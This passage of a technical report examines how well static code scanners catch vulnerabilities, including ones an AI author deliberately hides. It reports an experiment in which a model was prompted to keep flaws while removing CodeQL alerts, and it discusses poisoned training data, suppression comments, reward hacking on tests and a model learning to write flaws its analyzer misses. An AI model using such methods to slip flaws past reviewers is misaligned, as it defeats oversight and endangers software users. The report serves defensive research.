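One template copies data to a null pointer, which refers to no valid memory. It requires a null pointer and an integer greater than one, which sets the amount to copy. In the text-search program grep, Bug-Injector found a point where the pointer `lastout` was null and inserted a copy to it. Grep's own code had made the pointer null, so a scanner has to analyze that code to find the flaw. The test that reached this point also proves that the flaw is real.

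LAVA's developers and NIST both want an injected flaw to trigger only on rare inputs, because programmers would soon fix one that triggered all the time. Kashyap and colleagues doubt that this is necessary for testing static tools, since famous flaws such as Heartbleed, found in a widely used encryption library in 2014, occur on most inputs. Delaitre and colleagues accept that rarity arguably doesn't matter to a tool that never runs the code. It would matter to a saboteur, though, because a project's ordinary tests might expose a flaw that triggers often.

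### NIST's evaluation of 2018 to 2023

SATE VI, NIST's comparison of scanners on accidental and injected flaws, ran from 2018 to 2023, but the toolmakers scanned the programs in 2018 and 2019, so the results are for old versions of the tools. The main track had 15 participants, including Coverity, Fortify, CodeSonar and Infer, and a separate track covered sound analysis. CodeQL and Semgrep did not take part. NIST replaced the tools' names with letters and warns against using the results to rank products.

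For each flaw, the analysts recorded the steps that lead to it. They counted the flaw as found if an alert at one of the key steps described the weakness correctly. For each program, the averages below leave out tools that found nothing in it.

| Program | Flaws | Origin | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wireshark (C) | 49 | Accidental | 9% |
| Wireshark (C) | 26 | Injected, partly by hand | 29% |
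| SQLite (C) | 30 | Injected by Bug-Injector | 36% |
| Cyber Grand Challenge (C) | 111 | Programs written to contain flaws | 7% |
| DSpace (Java) | 18 | Accidental | 54% |
| DSpace (Java) | 12 | Injected, partly by hand | 68% |
| Sakai (Java) | 30 | Injected, partly by hand | 58% |

DARPA, the US defense research agency, ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, a competition for automatic defense systems. DSpace manages document archives, and Sakai is a learning platform.

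Recall was much higher on the two Java programs than on the C ones. The Java flaws were all SQL injections or cross-site scripting (getting a page to run an attacker's script), and NIST rated them all low or medium in complexity. Most of the C flaws involved memory. The type and complexity of a flaw therefore affected recall at least as much as whether someone had injected it.

A tool can also achieve high recall by raising alerts too freely. To check for this, NIST ran the tools on repaired versions of most programs and calculated a discrimination rate, the share of flaws that a tool reported in the flawed version but not in the repaired one. One tool found all 30 flaws in DSpace but still reported 26 of them after the repair, so its discrimination rate was 13%. In Wireshark, average recall across both kinds of flaw was 16% and average discrimination was 14%, which suggests that when the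 tools reported a flaw, they were mostly responding to the flaw itself.

#### Wireshark: the same tools on both kinds of flaw

Eleven tools scanned Wireshark, and three found none of the flaws. None of the other eight had a higher recall on accidental flaws than on injected ones, but the gap varied widely. Tool F found 42% of the injected flaws, more than any other tool, but only one of the 49 accidental ones. Tools G and C each found 31% of the injected flaws, but G found none of the accidental ones, while C found 18%, the highest share of any tool. A buyer who tested only on injected flaws would have chosen Tool F despite its low recall on accidental ones.

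NIST attributes the difference to the injected flaws being simpler on average. Its analysts rated each flaw by how hard it should be for static analysis to find, although they acknowledge that some ratings were subjective. They usually rated a flaw within one function as low complexity and one involving several functions as medium or higher. They rated a flaw as extreme if no analysis could be certain of deciding whether it was present.

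| Complexity | Accidental flaws | Injected flaws | Average recall of the eight tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 10 | 50% |
| Medium | 29 | 4 | 9% |
| High | 12 | 2 | 6% |
| Extreme | 2 | 10 | 1% |

Recall drops sharply when a flaw involves more than one function, as most of the accidental flaws did. But complexity explains only part of the gap in detection rates. If the tools had found flaws of each complexity at these average rates regardless of origin, they would have found about 13% of the accidental flaws and 21% of the injected ones. They actually found 9% and 29%, a wider gap, so something else about the injected flaws must also have made them easier to detect.

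The pattern doesn't hold for every type of flaw. The tools found accidental and injected buffer errors (reading or writing outside a block of memory) at similar rates on average. Several tools found accidental calculation errors, but none found any of the four injected ones. By contrast, most tools found injected errors in setting a variable's first value, while few found any accidental ones. These groups are small, but the results suggest that no single correction factor could convert a score on injected flaws into one on accidental flaws.

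#### Overlap between tools

The tools also tended to find the same flaws in Wireshark. Tools E and H each found 83% of the flaws the other found. Tools E, F and H each found everything that Tool G did, so adding Tool G to any of them would have found no more flaws. The best pair was Tools B and C, which together found 24 of the 75 flaws, or 32%, compared with 23% for Tool C alone.

Combining tools worked much better on Sakai, where two tools that each had 67% recall together found 29 of the 30 injected flaws. Delaitre and colleagues suggest combining tools with little overlap to find more flaws, and using agreement between independent tools to identify the alerts most likely to be correct. The GPT-4o programs show the same trade-off. Alerts on which CodeQL and Semgrep agreed had the highest precision but the lowest recall.

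#### Defects in the injected flaws

Nine of the 26 flaws injected into Wireshark came from one pattern, which moved a valid pointer far out of range by adding a large number to it. Delaitre and colleagues say a static tool can hardly tell such an address from a valid one, and that future evaluations should not use the pattern. Without those nine flaws, average recall on the injected flaws would have been about 45% instead of 29%. The injected set thus consisted largely of flaws that were either very easy or almost impossible to find, while most accidental flaws lie in between.

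The problems in SQLite were worse. Many of the flaws depended on a variable that the program sets once and no attacker could control. Ten flaws were a different kind of memory error from the one intended. In 14 of the repaired versions, the dangerous operation could never run, so a tool could ignore it without understanding the repair. NIST advises readers not to draw conclusions from the SQLite results, which include the highest average recall on any of the C programs.

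The testers created the flaws in Sakai by replacing safe database queries with ones that paste in the user's text, or by adding new queries of that kind. The repaired code used a different, safe function for building queries. A tool could therefore tell the two versions apart by the function's name, without checking whether the text had been filtered. A better test would have kept the risky function in the repaired version and filtered its input.

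The Cyber Grand Challenge programs, by contrast, were harder for the tools because they use their own functions for handling memory and text, with unfamiliar names and sometimes unusual behavior. Toolmakers can usually configure a scanner for such functions, but they may not have had time to do so. The problem resembles a missing library model, except that the source code of these functions was available. These functions may partly explain why recall was only 17% even on low-complexity flaws.

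### From injected flaws to evasive ones

Injected flaws can be easier to find than real ones, so a good score on them is a poor measure of how well a tool detects vulnerabilities that an author has tried to hide. Tool F had the best detection rate on the flaws injected into Wireshark, at 42%, but it still missed 15 of the 26.

If misses were independent, an author who could test drafts would need fewer than two attempts on average to get a flaw past Tool F, and ten to get one past a scanner with 90% recall. Ten attempts might deter a busy human, but they would take an AI model very little time.

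Someone inserting a vulnerability may not need to test drafts of it against scanners. In Wireshark, even the best tool missed 82% of the accidental flaws. A planted memory error of similar complexity in a large C program would probably have escaped any one of those tools on the first attempt. Newer tools may do better, but the results on the GPT-4o programs and WordPress plugins give little reason to expect high recall from CodeQL or the free edition of Semgrep with standard rules.

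### Scanning training data for insecure samples

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds harmful examples to a model's training data. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, August 2025) tested whether Semgrep could filter out poisoned code samples. Each sample paired an ordinary task description with Python code that did the task but contained a vulnerability. The descriptions contained no unusual word or other trigger that would reveal the attack. A model trained on such samples could learn to write insecure code for similar requests.

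Improta scanned sets of 1,200 samples with different numbers of insecure ones.

| Insecure samples | Found | Recall | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 91 | – |
| 60 | 35 | 58% | 80 | 30% |
| 120 | 73 | 61% | 62 | 54% |
| 240 | 149 | 62% | 38 | 80% |

Recall barely changed, while precision rose from 30% to 80%, mainly because insecure samples became more common. Improta notes that real attacks can work when less than 3% of the data is poisoned. If 1% of the samples were insecure, or 12 out of 1,200, Semgrep would find about seven of them and raise about 90 false alarms, for a precision of around 7%.

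Semgrep's false alarms fell from 91 to 38 when 240 insecure samples replaced secure ones. If each replaced the secure version of the same task, as in the attack that Improta describes, then 53 of the original false alarms were on those 240 secure versions. Semgrep would therefore have flagged 22% of the secure versions, compared with about 62% of the insecure versions that replaced them and 4% of the other 960 samples. Some of its success probably came from flagging risky operations whether or not the code performed them safely.

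False alarms matter less in a filter than in code review, because a developer with plenty of data can discard every flagged sample unread. With these rules, doing so would remove about 8% of the clean data and around 60% of the insecure samples. Improta also tried two methods for detecting anomalies in a trained model's internal representations. Both did worse than Semgrep, which Improta recommends as a first stage of defense.

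The insecure samples came from existing research datasets and other public code, which Improta checked and edited by hand. Nobody had written or edited them to evade Semgrep. But Semgrep is free to download, so an attacker could have scanned the 240 insecure samples beforehand and found the 91 that raised no alert.

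## Testing a scanner against an author who sees its alerts

An attacker can scan finished samples of insecure code and keep those that raise no alert. An author who sees the scanner's alerts can also start with a flaw that the scanner reports and revise the code until the alert disappears. To measure how often this works, testers have to modify flawed code and then check that the flaw is still there.

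### The procedure

The test compares a scanner's reports on two versions of a program. Let A be a scanner with fixed settings, P a program in which A reports a flaw f, and T a change to P that keeps f. A passes if it also reports f in T(P). The testers don't need a complete list of the flaws in P. Recall is hard to measure on real programs because it requires such a list.

Software testers call this metamorphic testing. *StaAgent* (2025) describes earlier work that applied it to static analyzers, using sample programs from existing test suites and documentation. Cao and colleagues instead start from real vulnerabilities and have a language model write the changes. Their test of CodeQL has six steps:

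1. Scan programs with confirmed vulnerabilities and keep the flaws that the scanner reports correctly. If the scanner never raised an alert, there is none to remove.
2. Show a model the alert and the code around it. Ask for a change that keeps the flaw, removes the alert and looks like ordinary maintenance.
3. Scan the result with the same version, rules and settings, so that only the code can explain a difference.
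4. Have a person trace the data through the new code to check that the flaw survived. A genuine fix, a broken program and an evasive flaw can all produce a clean scan.
5. For each apparent success, undo one part of the change and scan again. If the alert returns, that part caused the loss.
6. As a control, have the same model edit the same functions without seeing the alert.

The fourth step takes the most human work. One researcher checked all 514 valid attempts, and another rechecked every success and a random tenth of the rest. They were therefore more likely to miss a success than to count a false one, so the rates below are probably slightly too low.

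### CodeQL on 172 known flaws

The results, from November 2026, cover real vulnerabilities in packages from npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. The dataset's creators had marked each vulnerability's source and sink by hand. Cao and colleagues began with 259 source-sink pairs. CodeQL reported 173 of them closely enough to match, and the researchers dropped one because its code was compressed into a form that is hard to read. That left 172 flows, or routes from a source to a sink.

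Claude Opus 4.7 made three attempts on each flow. It could change only one function, which the rest of the program still had to be able to call as before. Each attempt started from scratch, with no information about the results of earlier ones.

| Type of flaw | Flows | Attempts that removed the alert | Flows that lost their alert at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 105 | 53 of 314 (17%) | 33 (31%) |
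| Command injection | 60 | 16 of 179 (9%) | 11 (18%) |
| Cross-site scripting | 7 | 1 of 21 (5%) | 1 (14%) |
| All | 172 | 70 of 514 (13.6%) | 45 (26.2%) |

One attempt removed the alert on 13.6% of flows, two attempts on 21.1% and three on 26.2%. If every flow had been equally easy to get past CodeQL, three attempts would have succeeded on about 35% (1 − 0.864³), so some flows were evidently much easier than others. The share was still rising at the third attempt.

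In 63 of the 70 successes, CodeQL raised no alert of the same kind anywhere in the changed function. In the other seven, it no longer reported the original flow but still flagged the function because of a different flow, so a reviewer would have had a reason to look there.

The model's work cost about $23, or 51 cents for each flow the scanner stopped flagging. That doesn't include the researchers' time, but an author who already understands the flaw would have much less to check.

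### What the control shows

Without the alert, the same model removed no alerts in 516 attempts. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 0.7% per attempt. These edits changed a median of 14 lines, compared with three for the successful ones, so the amount of rewriting doesn't explain the difference.

Ordinary refactoring therefore rarely makes CodeQL stop detecting a flaw, at least when this model does it. But the control doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the alert, because its prompt also had a different goal. It asked for more readable code without mentioning a vulnerability or a scanner, whereas the main prompt asked the model to keep the flaw and remove the alert. Another group, given the evasive goal but no alert, would separate the two effects. It would probably have succeeded sometimes, so withholding the alert would probably prevent fewer than the full 26.2%.

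The control was also less varied than a reader might assume from the number 516, because its three attempts on a function usually produced the same refactoring. When the model saw the alert, it tried different changes in different places.

### How much weight the result can bear

A single gap in CodeQL's library models explains 43 of the 70 successes, and all 43 were path traversals. If GitHub closed that gap, the other 27 successes would cover between 16 and 22 of the 172 flows, or 9% to 13%. The benefit could be smaller, because an author who found that route closed might look for another. Cao and colleagues note that GitHub may have left the gap deliberately to limit false alarms. All 70 changes still worked on a later release of CodeQL.

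The test covers only JavaScript, and 61% of its flows are path traversals. CodeQL has separate library models for other languages, and those may have more or fewer gaps. The researchers confirmed that untrusted data still reached the dangerous operation without an effective check, which is strong evidence that the flaw survived, but they did not attack the changed programs to demonstrate a working exploit.

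It is also unclear how many of the changes would have passed code review. The researchers themselves judged whether a change looked like ordinary maintenance, and they knew whether it had worked. No maintainer of a real project took part. The 26.2% is the rate of evading the scanner alone, so the rate of evading both the scanner and a careful reviewer must be lower.

The test also favored CodeQL in other ways. The model had only three attempts, and the researchers didn't give it CodeQL's rules or the results of a new scan. GitHub's repair agent already gets more feedback, because it can rescan its own drafts.

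The test also started from flaws that CodeQL reports, which a saboteur doesn't need to do. If a scanner reports 60% of some class of flaws and an author can remove the alert on 26.2% of those, the scanner's recall drops to about 44% (0.6 × 0.738). But an author who can choose the flaw would pick one from the 40% that the scanner already misses. The ability to remove alerts matters most when the author can't choose, as when a project assigns an agent to repair a vulnerability that CodeQL has already found.

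### Whether more scanners help

The researchers ran the same changed code through two more tools. ODGen follows data from source to sink, as CodeQL does, but its developers built it independently. njsscan, which is based on Semgrep, looks for patterns around dangerous operations and doesn't follow data. For each tool, the comparison includes only flaws that the tool had reported in the original code, which left 93 flows for ODGen and 63 for njsscan, mostly path traversals.

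| Additional scanner | Missed after CodeQL's alert disappeared | Missed while CodeQL still raised its alert |
|---|---|---|
| ODGen | 32 of 43 (74%) | 57 of 235 (24%) |
| njsscan | 19 of 33 (58%) | 75 of 155 (48%) |

The model received no alerts from ODGen, but most of the changes that CodeQL missed also got past ODGen. Both tools missed 32 of the 278 changes, compared with about 14 if their misses had been unrelated. The tools in NIST's evaluation also tended to miss the same flaws, but nobody had designed those flaws to evade a scanner.

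One kind of change accounts for 31 of the 32 cases of overlap. ODGen missed only one of the other seven changes that had escaped CodeQL. Cao and colleagues found that the two tools lost track of the data for different internal reasons, so fixing one would not fix the other. But fixing either would remove most of this overlap.

njsscan missed about half of the flaws whether or not CodeQL still reported them, so its misses seem to be largely independent of CodeQL's. That makes it a better complement in principle. Of the 30 evasive changes that all three tools could be compared on, 16 (53%) escaped all of them, with a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 70%. njsscan alone caught nine, ODGen alone caught two, and both caught three.

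Even these figures overstate how well the additional tools did, because an alert of the right type anywhere in the package counted as a catch. The test also included no repaired code, so a tool could catch every evasive change by flagging every use of a dangerous operation. Such a tool would also flag every genuine fix, so it couldn't help a reviewer tell the fixes from the evasive changes.

An additional scanner is still worth running if it takes few resources, preferably one that works by a different method. It will probably help most if the author can't see its alerts. The model in this test was given only CodeQL's alerts, and an author who also saw njsscan's could revise the code until neither tool raised an alert.

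Some projects may already have private checks of this kind. According to GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning*, GitHub's repair agent tests its fixes against CodeQL's standard set of queries, and can't confirm that a fix resolves alerts from custom queries or the extended set. If a project runs those additional queries before merging, and the agent can't run them itself, the project has a check that the agent hasn't revised its code against.

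### Settings and suppressions

In the CodeQL test, the author could remove an alert only by changing the program. A project can create the same conditions by loading the scanner's version, rules and list of excluded files from a location the author can't write to.

Suppression comments are harder to control because they are part of the code. A comment next to a line can make Semgrep ignore a match there, and a central setting controls whether these comments work. Semgrep still records the finding and marks it as ignored, so a project that allows the comments can give reviewers a list of suppressed findings.

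Some AI tools can write suppressions. The agent in *CodeCureAgent* (2025) decides whether a warning is correct, then repairs the code if it is or adds a suppression if it isn't. The agent is prompted to prefer single-line suppressions, because a wider one could also hide warnings about code added later. Automating this work saves honest developers a lot of tedium, but an untrusted author with the same ability could dismiss the alerts on its own code.

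GitHub has a setting that controls who can dismiss an alert, but it doesn't cover alerts that close because the code has changed. Anyone who can push to a pull request can add a change that triggers a new scan. If the scanner no longer reports the problem, GitHub closes the alert and removes its note from the pull request, so an evasive author doesn't need permission to dismiss the alert.

### Checking what the scanner covered

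A scan can also be clean because the tool never analyzed the flawed code. Evron (2026), in *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, examined 12 open-source scanners, most of which combine a language model with conventional analysis. Evron found 13 kinds of weak point where a tool could lose a real vulnerability, usually with no sign in the report. Evron advises users to read a clean report as "no finding was produced", and toolmakers to record errors and timeouts as "not analyzed". Both recommendations make sense for ordinary static scanners too.

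CodeQL's users can check part of its coverage on GitHub's tool status page, which shows the percentage of files scanned in each language and offers lists of the files and rules (*About the tool status page*). The US Department of Veterans Affairs tells its developers to use this page to look for files that CodeQL has skipped (*Source code not scanned*).

The percentage can be misleading, however. GitHub counts a file as scanned if CodeQL processed some of its lines, and calculates the percentage after removing any files that the project's settings exclude. A project could have 100% coverage even though CodeQL ignored a whole folder. The page also covers only the default branch, so it leaves out unmerged changes. For code from an untrusted author, it is safer to compare the changed files with the record of files scanned for that change, and to have someone review any that are missing from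 the record.

Scanning only the changed files isn't enough, because a change in one file can make code in an unchanged file unsafe. Evron recommends also running full scans, and clearing stored results after a tool update so that the scanner analyzes the code again instead of reusing old results.

A project can test whether an alert would reach the reviewer by planting known flaws in a separate copy of its code and running the whole process on it. A list of files doesn't show this. One textbook flaw for each important rule will show whether the rules run at all, which matters because Evron found scanners that came with checks they never used.

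Detecting a partial failure takes more planted flaws. If a fault in the process drops 10% of files at random, planting 22 flaws in different files gives a 90% chance that at least one goes unreported (1 − 0.9²²).

Textbook flaws can show whether the process works, but a project would need altered versions of them to test whether it can resist evasion, as in the CodeQL test. Cao and colleagues suggest that toolmakers repeat their test whenever they revise rules or library models. The model's share of the cost is small, at $23 a run.

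### When an alert disappears

Toolmakers often judge a repair mainly by whether the alert disappears. *What is an Application Card?* describes how GitHub tests its automatic fixes on more than 2,300 alerts. GitHub applies each fix and checks whether the alert has gone, whether the fix has introduced new alerts or syntax errors, and whether it has changed the results of the project's tests. GitHub also checks many of the successful fixes by hand, and warns that a suggested fix may leave the vulnerability in place.

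Those automatic checks are reasonable for an honest author, but none of them tests the flaw directly, so a change that evades the scanner but keeps the program working as before could pass them all.

Repairs made in good faith can also fail. *PredicateFix* (2025) tests a method for repairing code that triggers alerts, and manual inspection found that 85% of the repairs counted as successful were correct. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) gives an example from PyYAML, a Python library for reading data files, where an incomplete fix for one vulnerability left a way to run hostile code.

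Ordinary tests are a weak safeguard against an author who is trying to pass them. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), researchers had models write patches that passed a programming task's tests but behaved differently from the correct solution. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of 49 tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%.

Testing the vulnerability itself is better and much stricter than relying on a clean scan. *PATCHEVAL* (2025) runs an attack that works on the old code and should fail on the new code, then tests the program's normal functions, all in an isolated environment. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) reports results from a 2025 benchmark in which the best of twelve models fixed only five of 23 Python vulnerabilities (21.7%) when the original attack had to fail afterward. Newer models would probably do better.

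The author of the change should not be able to see or edit the attack. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists visible tests and modifiable test programs among the shortcuts that coding agents can exploit. An author who knew the exact attack could block that one input and leave the rest of the flaw intact. Trying several variants of the attack reduces this risk, as does having a person trace the data from source to sink in the new code.

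Sometimes the attack will also fail on the old code, perhaps because the alert was false or the tester didn't find the right input. This will be common, since between a third and a half of the CodeQL and Semgrep alerts on the GPT-4o programs were wrong. The test then gives no evidence about the change, and a person has to read the code before closing the alert.

An agent that scans its own drafts can also make an alert disappear before it opens a pull request, so the reviewer sees only the final code with a clean scan. A project can avoid this by saving the result of every scan during the agent's session in a log that the agent can't edit. The reviewer can then treat each alert that disappeared during the session as open.

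### The cost of withholding alerts

Alerts help honest authors fix mistakes, which is a reason to show them even though hiding them would be simpler. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) measured how much alerts help in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*. They tested several ways of giving scanner feedback to three language models writing Python programs. In one, Semgrep ran after each new line. When it raised an alert, the system deleted the code from the flagged line onward and added the alert to the prompt, with advice on how to avoid the problem.

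The benefit was clearest for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, a set of 73 tasks chosen because scanners flag typical solutions to them. The last column compares how much text the model wrote.

| Feedback | Working and secure | Working, with no alerts | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 10.0% | 1× |
| Semgrep alerts | 64.4% | 57.1% | 1.7× |
| The model's own review, with no scanner | 63.5% | 26.5% | 18.3× |

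The alerts increased the share of working programs with clean scans by 47 percentage points, but the share that worked and were secure rose by only 12. Many of the original alerts were false, so removing them made no difference to security. In other cases the alert disappeared but the program was still insecure. Another language model judged security in this test. On a sample, it agreed with one human expert 74% of the time and with a second 72% of the time.

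Lunghi and colleagues tested three models on RiskyPy without asking them to evade the scanner. They made 12 comparisons between models with scanner feedback and the same models without it. With feedback, the share of working programs with no alerts rose significantly in all 12, but the share that were working and secure rose significantly in only two, both with DeepSeek.

Alerts were less useful to the models on other tasks. On the SecEvalPlus tasks, the scanners flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure, so the models received little feedback. On BaxBench, which tests web applications, feedback made the results worse. Semgrep flagged a network setting that the tasks required, and the models removed it in 79 of 83 cases despite an instruction to put the task first. DeepSeek's share of programs that were both working and secure fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

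DeepSeek improved most on RiskyPy when it repaired finished programs using a scanner's report, which raised its share of working and secure programs to 66.2%. Withholding alerts could therefore lower that share by about 12 to 14 percentage points for a capable, honest model on tasks that suit the scanner well. DeepSeek recovered most of that loss by reviewing its own code without a scanner, but this took about 11 times as much output as using line-by-line alerts. The experiment didn't test CodeQL, which was too slow to run after every line, and its alerts may help more than Semgrep's.

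Hiding a scanner's alerts from the author seems worth the drawbacks when the change is sensitive and the project has reason to distrust the author. Someone else can then make any repairs. For routine work, a project could show the author one scanner's alerts, log them, and keep a different scanner or a set of custom rules private.

Hiding a public scanner's alerts may not achieve much. Anyone can install Semgrep's free edition, so an agent with a command line and internet access could use it to scan its own drafts. The project would have to block this or use rules the agent can't obtain.

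The model may also have learned from a scanner during its training. *PurpCode* (2025) included code analyzers in the checks that determined a model's rewards. The model first learned that an answer with no code always counted as secure, so *PurpCode* changed the rules to give full reward only for secure answers that contained code. A model could also learn to write flawed code that the analyzer misses, which would be much harder to notice than missing code. A scanner that played no part in the model's training is therefore a better choice for the private check, if the project can find out which scanners were used.

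## Stricter static analysis: proofs of absence and human-guided search

The scanners described so far pass any code in which they find no flaw, so an author may get a clean scan by writing code that they can't follow. A stricter checker rejects every program that it can't show to be free of a stated class of flaw, including programs it can't follow.

This is sound analysis. Because of its false alarms, some programmers have to rewrite harmless code or ask a reviewer for an exception. A programmer trying to evade the checker can still look for a flaw outside the stated class or a mistake in the checker's assumptions, or try to talk a reviewer into an exception.

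### Keeping location data off the network

*Collaborative Verification of Information Flow for a High-Assurance App Store* (Ernst, Just and colleagues, 2014) presents a checker of this kind for Android apps written in Java, called the Information Flow Type-checker (IFT). A Java type specifies what a variable can hold, such as a number or text. IFT adds labels for the sources the data may have come from and the sinks it may go to. A separate policy file lists every permitted flow, and IFT forbids all others.

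Suppose a small app has this policy, in which `LITERAL` means text or numbers that the programmer wrote into the code:

```
LOCATION -> DISPLAY
LITERAL  -> DISPLAY, INTERNET
```

The app contains this function:

```java
void share(@Source(LOCATION) String position) {
    String text = "I am at " + position;
    show(text);      // show's parameter is labeled @Sink(DISPLAY)
    upload(text);    // upload's parameter is labeled @Sink(INTERNET)
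}
```

IFT checks it in four steps:

1. The label on `position` means that its value may come from the phone's location.
2. The variable `text` combines a literal with `position`, so IFT infers that its sources are {LITERAL, LOCATION}.
3. The policy lets both of those sources reach the display, so the call to `show` passes.
4. The policy lets only LITERAL reach the internet. Because `text` may also contain location data, IFT rejects the call to `upload`.

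In general, a program may pass a value v to a parameter p only if sources(v) ⊆ sources(p) and sinks(p) ⊆ sinks(v). The parameter's label must include every source the value may have come from, and the value's label must allow every sink the parameter may flow to.

The app's author writes the labels, but IFT checks them. If the author relabeled `position` as text that the user typed, IFT would report an error wherever the program passed in the real location, because Android's location functions have their own labels. The author could instead add `LOCATION -> INTERNET` to the policy. IFT would then accept the code, but a human auditor compares the policy with the app's purpose, and the policies in the researchers' experiments averaged only six lines. A map app may need that flow, which its policy can limit to one named server, but a calculator doesn't need it.

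IFT also has to handle Java programs that choose which function to call while they run, by looking up its name. It identified the single possible target of such calls in 96% of cases. For the rest it makes cautious assumptions, which can cause false alarms but not misses. CodeQL's JavaScript analysis instead risks misses when a program uses library functions it has no model for. A checker that rejects too much code can be unusable, so the IFT team worked on how it handles calls by name and messages between parts of an app. According to the team's final report, the University of Washington's *Static Program Analysis for Reliable, Trusted Apps* (2017), this made the analysis about a hundred times more precise on average across ten real apps.

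### Five red teams against one checker

DARPA funded IFT under its Automated Program Analysis for Cybersecurity (APAC) program, which aimed to keep malicious apps out of military app stores. To test IFT, DARPA hired five companies as red teams, with a total of 20 people, most of them full-time security analysts. The teams had IFT's source code and documentation, along with the researchers' analysis of its weaknesses.

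The red teams delivered 72 apps in five batches over eight months. They received the researchers' results for the first three batches and used them to make later malware harder to find. Fifty-seven of the apps contained Trojans, malicious functions hidden in a program that appears useful.

| What the Trojan did | Trojans | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Moved data between resources covered by Android's own permissions | 19 | 19 |
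| Used a source or sink that IFT adds, such as random numbers or log files | 17 | 17 |
| Broke a narrower rule, such as a limit to one server | 11 | 9 |
| Caused harm without a forbidden information flow | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 57 | 45 |

Ernst and colleagues report that IFT caught 96% of the Trojans that involved information flow (45 of 47) and 82% of all Trojans. The second figure matches 47 of 57, so it seems to count the two information-flow Trojans that IFT missed as caught. The rate without them is 79% (45 of 57). In both of the missed apps, the data was allowed to reach its destination only after encryption, a condition that IFT's policies couldn't yet express.

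Only 4% of the information-flow Trojans got past IFT, although their authors knew its whole design. In the CodeQL test, an author who saw only the alerts got 26% of the flaws past the scanner. The two results are only loosely comparable because the flaws, languages and authors all differed. Catching a Trojan with IFT also required human judgment. The red teams supplied no labels or policies and described each app in only a few sentences, so the researchers had to decide which flows the app's purpose justified. One newsreader, for example, used random numbers to make the phone vibrate. IFT could expose that flow, but a person had to recognize that a newsreader doesn't need it.

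The researchers also improved IFT during the exercise after seeing red-team apps. Among other changes, they added random numbers and the time of day as sources. They acknowledge that IFT may have become tuned to these teams' malware, so new attackers might do better against a fixed version.

For two of the batches, DARPA also hired a control team of four PhD students with about as much programming experience as the researchers. The control team used existing analysis tools.

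| | Apps classified correctly | Average time per app |
|---|---|---|
| Third batch, IFT team | 80% | 42 minutes |
| Third batch, control team | 60% | 9.5 hours |
| Fifth batch, IFT team | 75% | 1.25 hours |
| Fifth batch, control team | 63% | 2.3 hours |

These scores include harmless apps and every type of Trojan. The IFT team was faster and more accurate in both batches, but its lead was smaller in the second. The team also used simple tools that search for suspicious code, so its lead wasn't due to IFT alone.

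### What fell outside the proof

Of the ten Trojans without a forbidden flow, seven drained the battery or slowed the phone, two corrupted data, and one tricked users into tapping something they didn't intend to. All ten were malicious, even though a proof that they sent no data to a forbidden place would have been correct. By design, IFT also excludes phishing and side channels (leaks through effects such as timing or battery use).

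A program can also leak a secret without copying it. If the secret determines which branch runs, an observer may be able to work it out from what the program does next. IFT flags every condition that depends on sensitive data for an auditor to read, but it doesn't prove that such leaks are absent.

The red teams at first used location, time or random numbers to trigger their malware, but stopped because IFT's warnings made these triggers easy to find. None of their apps leaked data through a branch, so the exercise gives no evidence on how well auditors would notice such a leak. The researchers don't know whether the red teams found such leaks too difficult to create or didn't think of them.

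### What the checking cost

Members of the research team added labels to 11 apps with 9,437 lines of code in total. They needed 580 labels, or about six per 100 lines, and took about 26 hours. They spent most of that time understanding code they had never seen, so the original programmers would probably have been faster.

Two graduate students who were new to both IFT and the apps then acted as auditors. They took about 30 minutes per 1,000 lines and spent 35% of their time comparing policies with app descriptions. They spent the rest on exceptions and on the 27% of conditions that involved sensitive data. At the same rate, auditing a 100,000-line program would take about 50 hours.

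This is the work it took people in 2014. An AI author could now write the labels, and nobody would have to trust its honesty, because IFT checks them against the code. The audit is harder to hand over to an AI because it depends on a judgment about what the program should do.

### Astrée and Frama-C on NIST's tests

IFT looks for data leaks in Java. For C, where memory errors are a major concern, NIST tested two sound analyzers in a separate track of SATE VI. Astrée is a commercial tool for safety-critical software, and Frama-C is an open-source suite. NIST judged them by its Ockham criteria, named after the philosopher William of Ockham:

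- The tool's makers must claim that it is sound.
- For at least one class of flaw, the tool must reach a verdict on at least 75% of the places in the code where that flaw could occur.
- None of its verdicts may be wrong.

When a sound tool raises no alarm at a place in the code, that counts as a finding that the flaw is absent there. A single missed flaw would therefore disqualify the tool as sound.

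The test programs came from Juliet, a collection of small artificial programs with deliberate bugs.

| | Flawed places counted | Flawed places reported | Alarms processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrée | 18,954 | All | 36,316 |
| Frama-C | 18,826 | All | 42,056 |

Delaitre and colleagues concluded that both tools met the criteria. They didn't calculate the 75% figure, but inferred from the thousands of alarms that the tools would meet it. The alarm counts don't give the tools' precision, because many alarms at places missing from the list of known bugs were also correct. Astrée's alarms alone led NIST to fix thousands of mistakes in that list.

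The ordinary scanners in the same evaluation found an average of 9% of the accidental flaws in Wireshark. But Juliet's programs are far simpler than Wireshark, and NIST left out code that the tools didn't support. For Astrée, it excluded C++ files, Windows-specific code and several types of flaw that the tool doesn't check for. For Frama-C, the exclusions included programs that use `gets`, an unsafe function for reading text, because the tool's model of that library function was wrong. The evaluators also resolved disagreements between the tools and the bug list by hand. The perfect scores are therefore good evidence that the tools are sound on the code they support, but they can't be used to predict how many false alarms a large program would produce.

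These tools also take work to set up. They need details of the machine that will run the program, such as the size of an integer. The evaluators needed three or four full days of experiments, reading and help from the toolmakers before the tools reported the errors they were looking for. Frama-C stops its analysis when it reaches an error that makes the program's later behavior undefined. Developers have to fix that error and rerun the tool before they can rely on the absence of later alarms.

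The flaws injected into Juliet were not designed to evade detection. This matters less in a test of a tool that proves flaws absent than in a test of an ordinary scanner, because a valid proof covers the code whatever its author intended. An author trying to evade the proof would have to find a case where its assumptions are false.

### Searching with a tool's help

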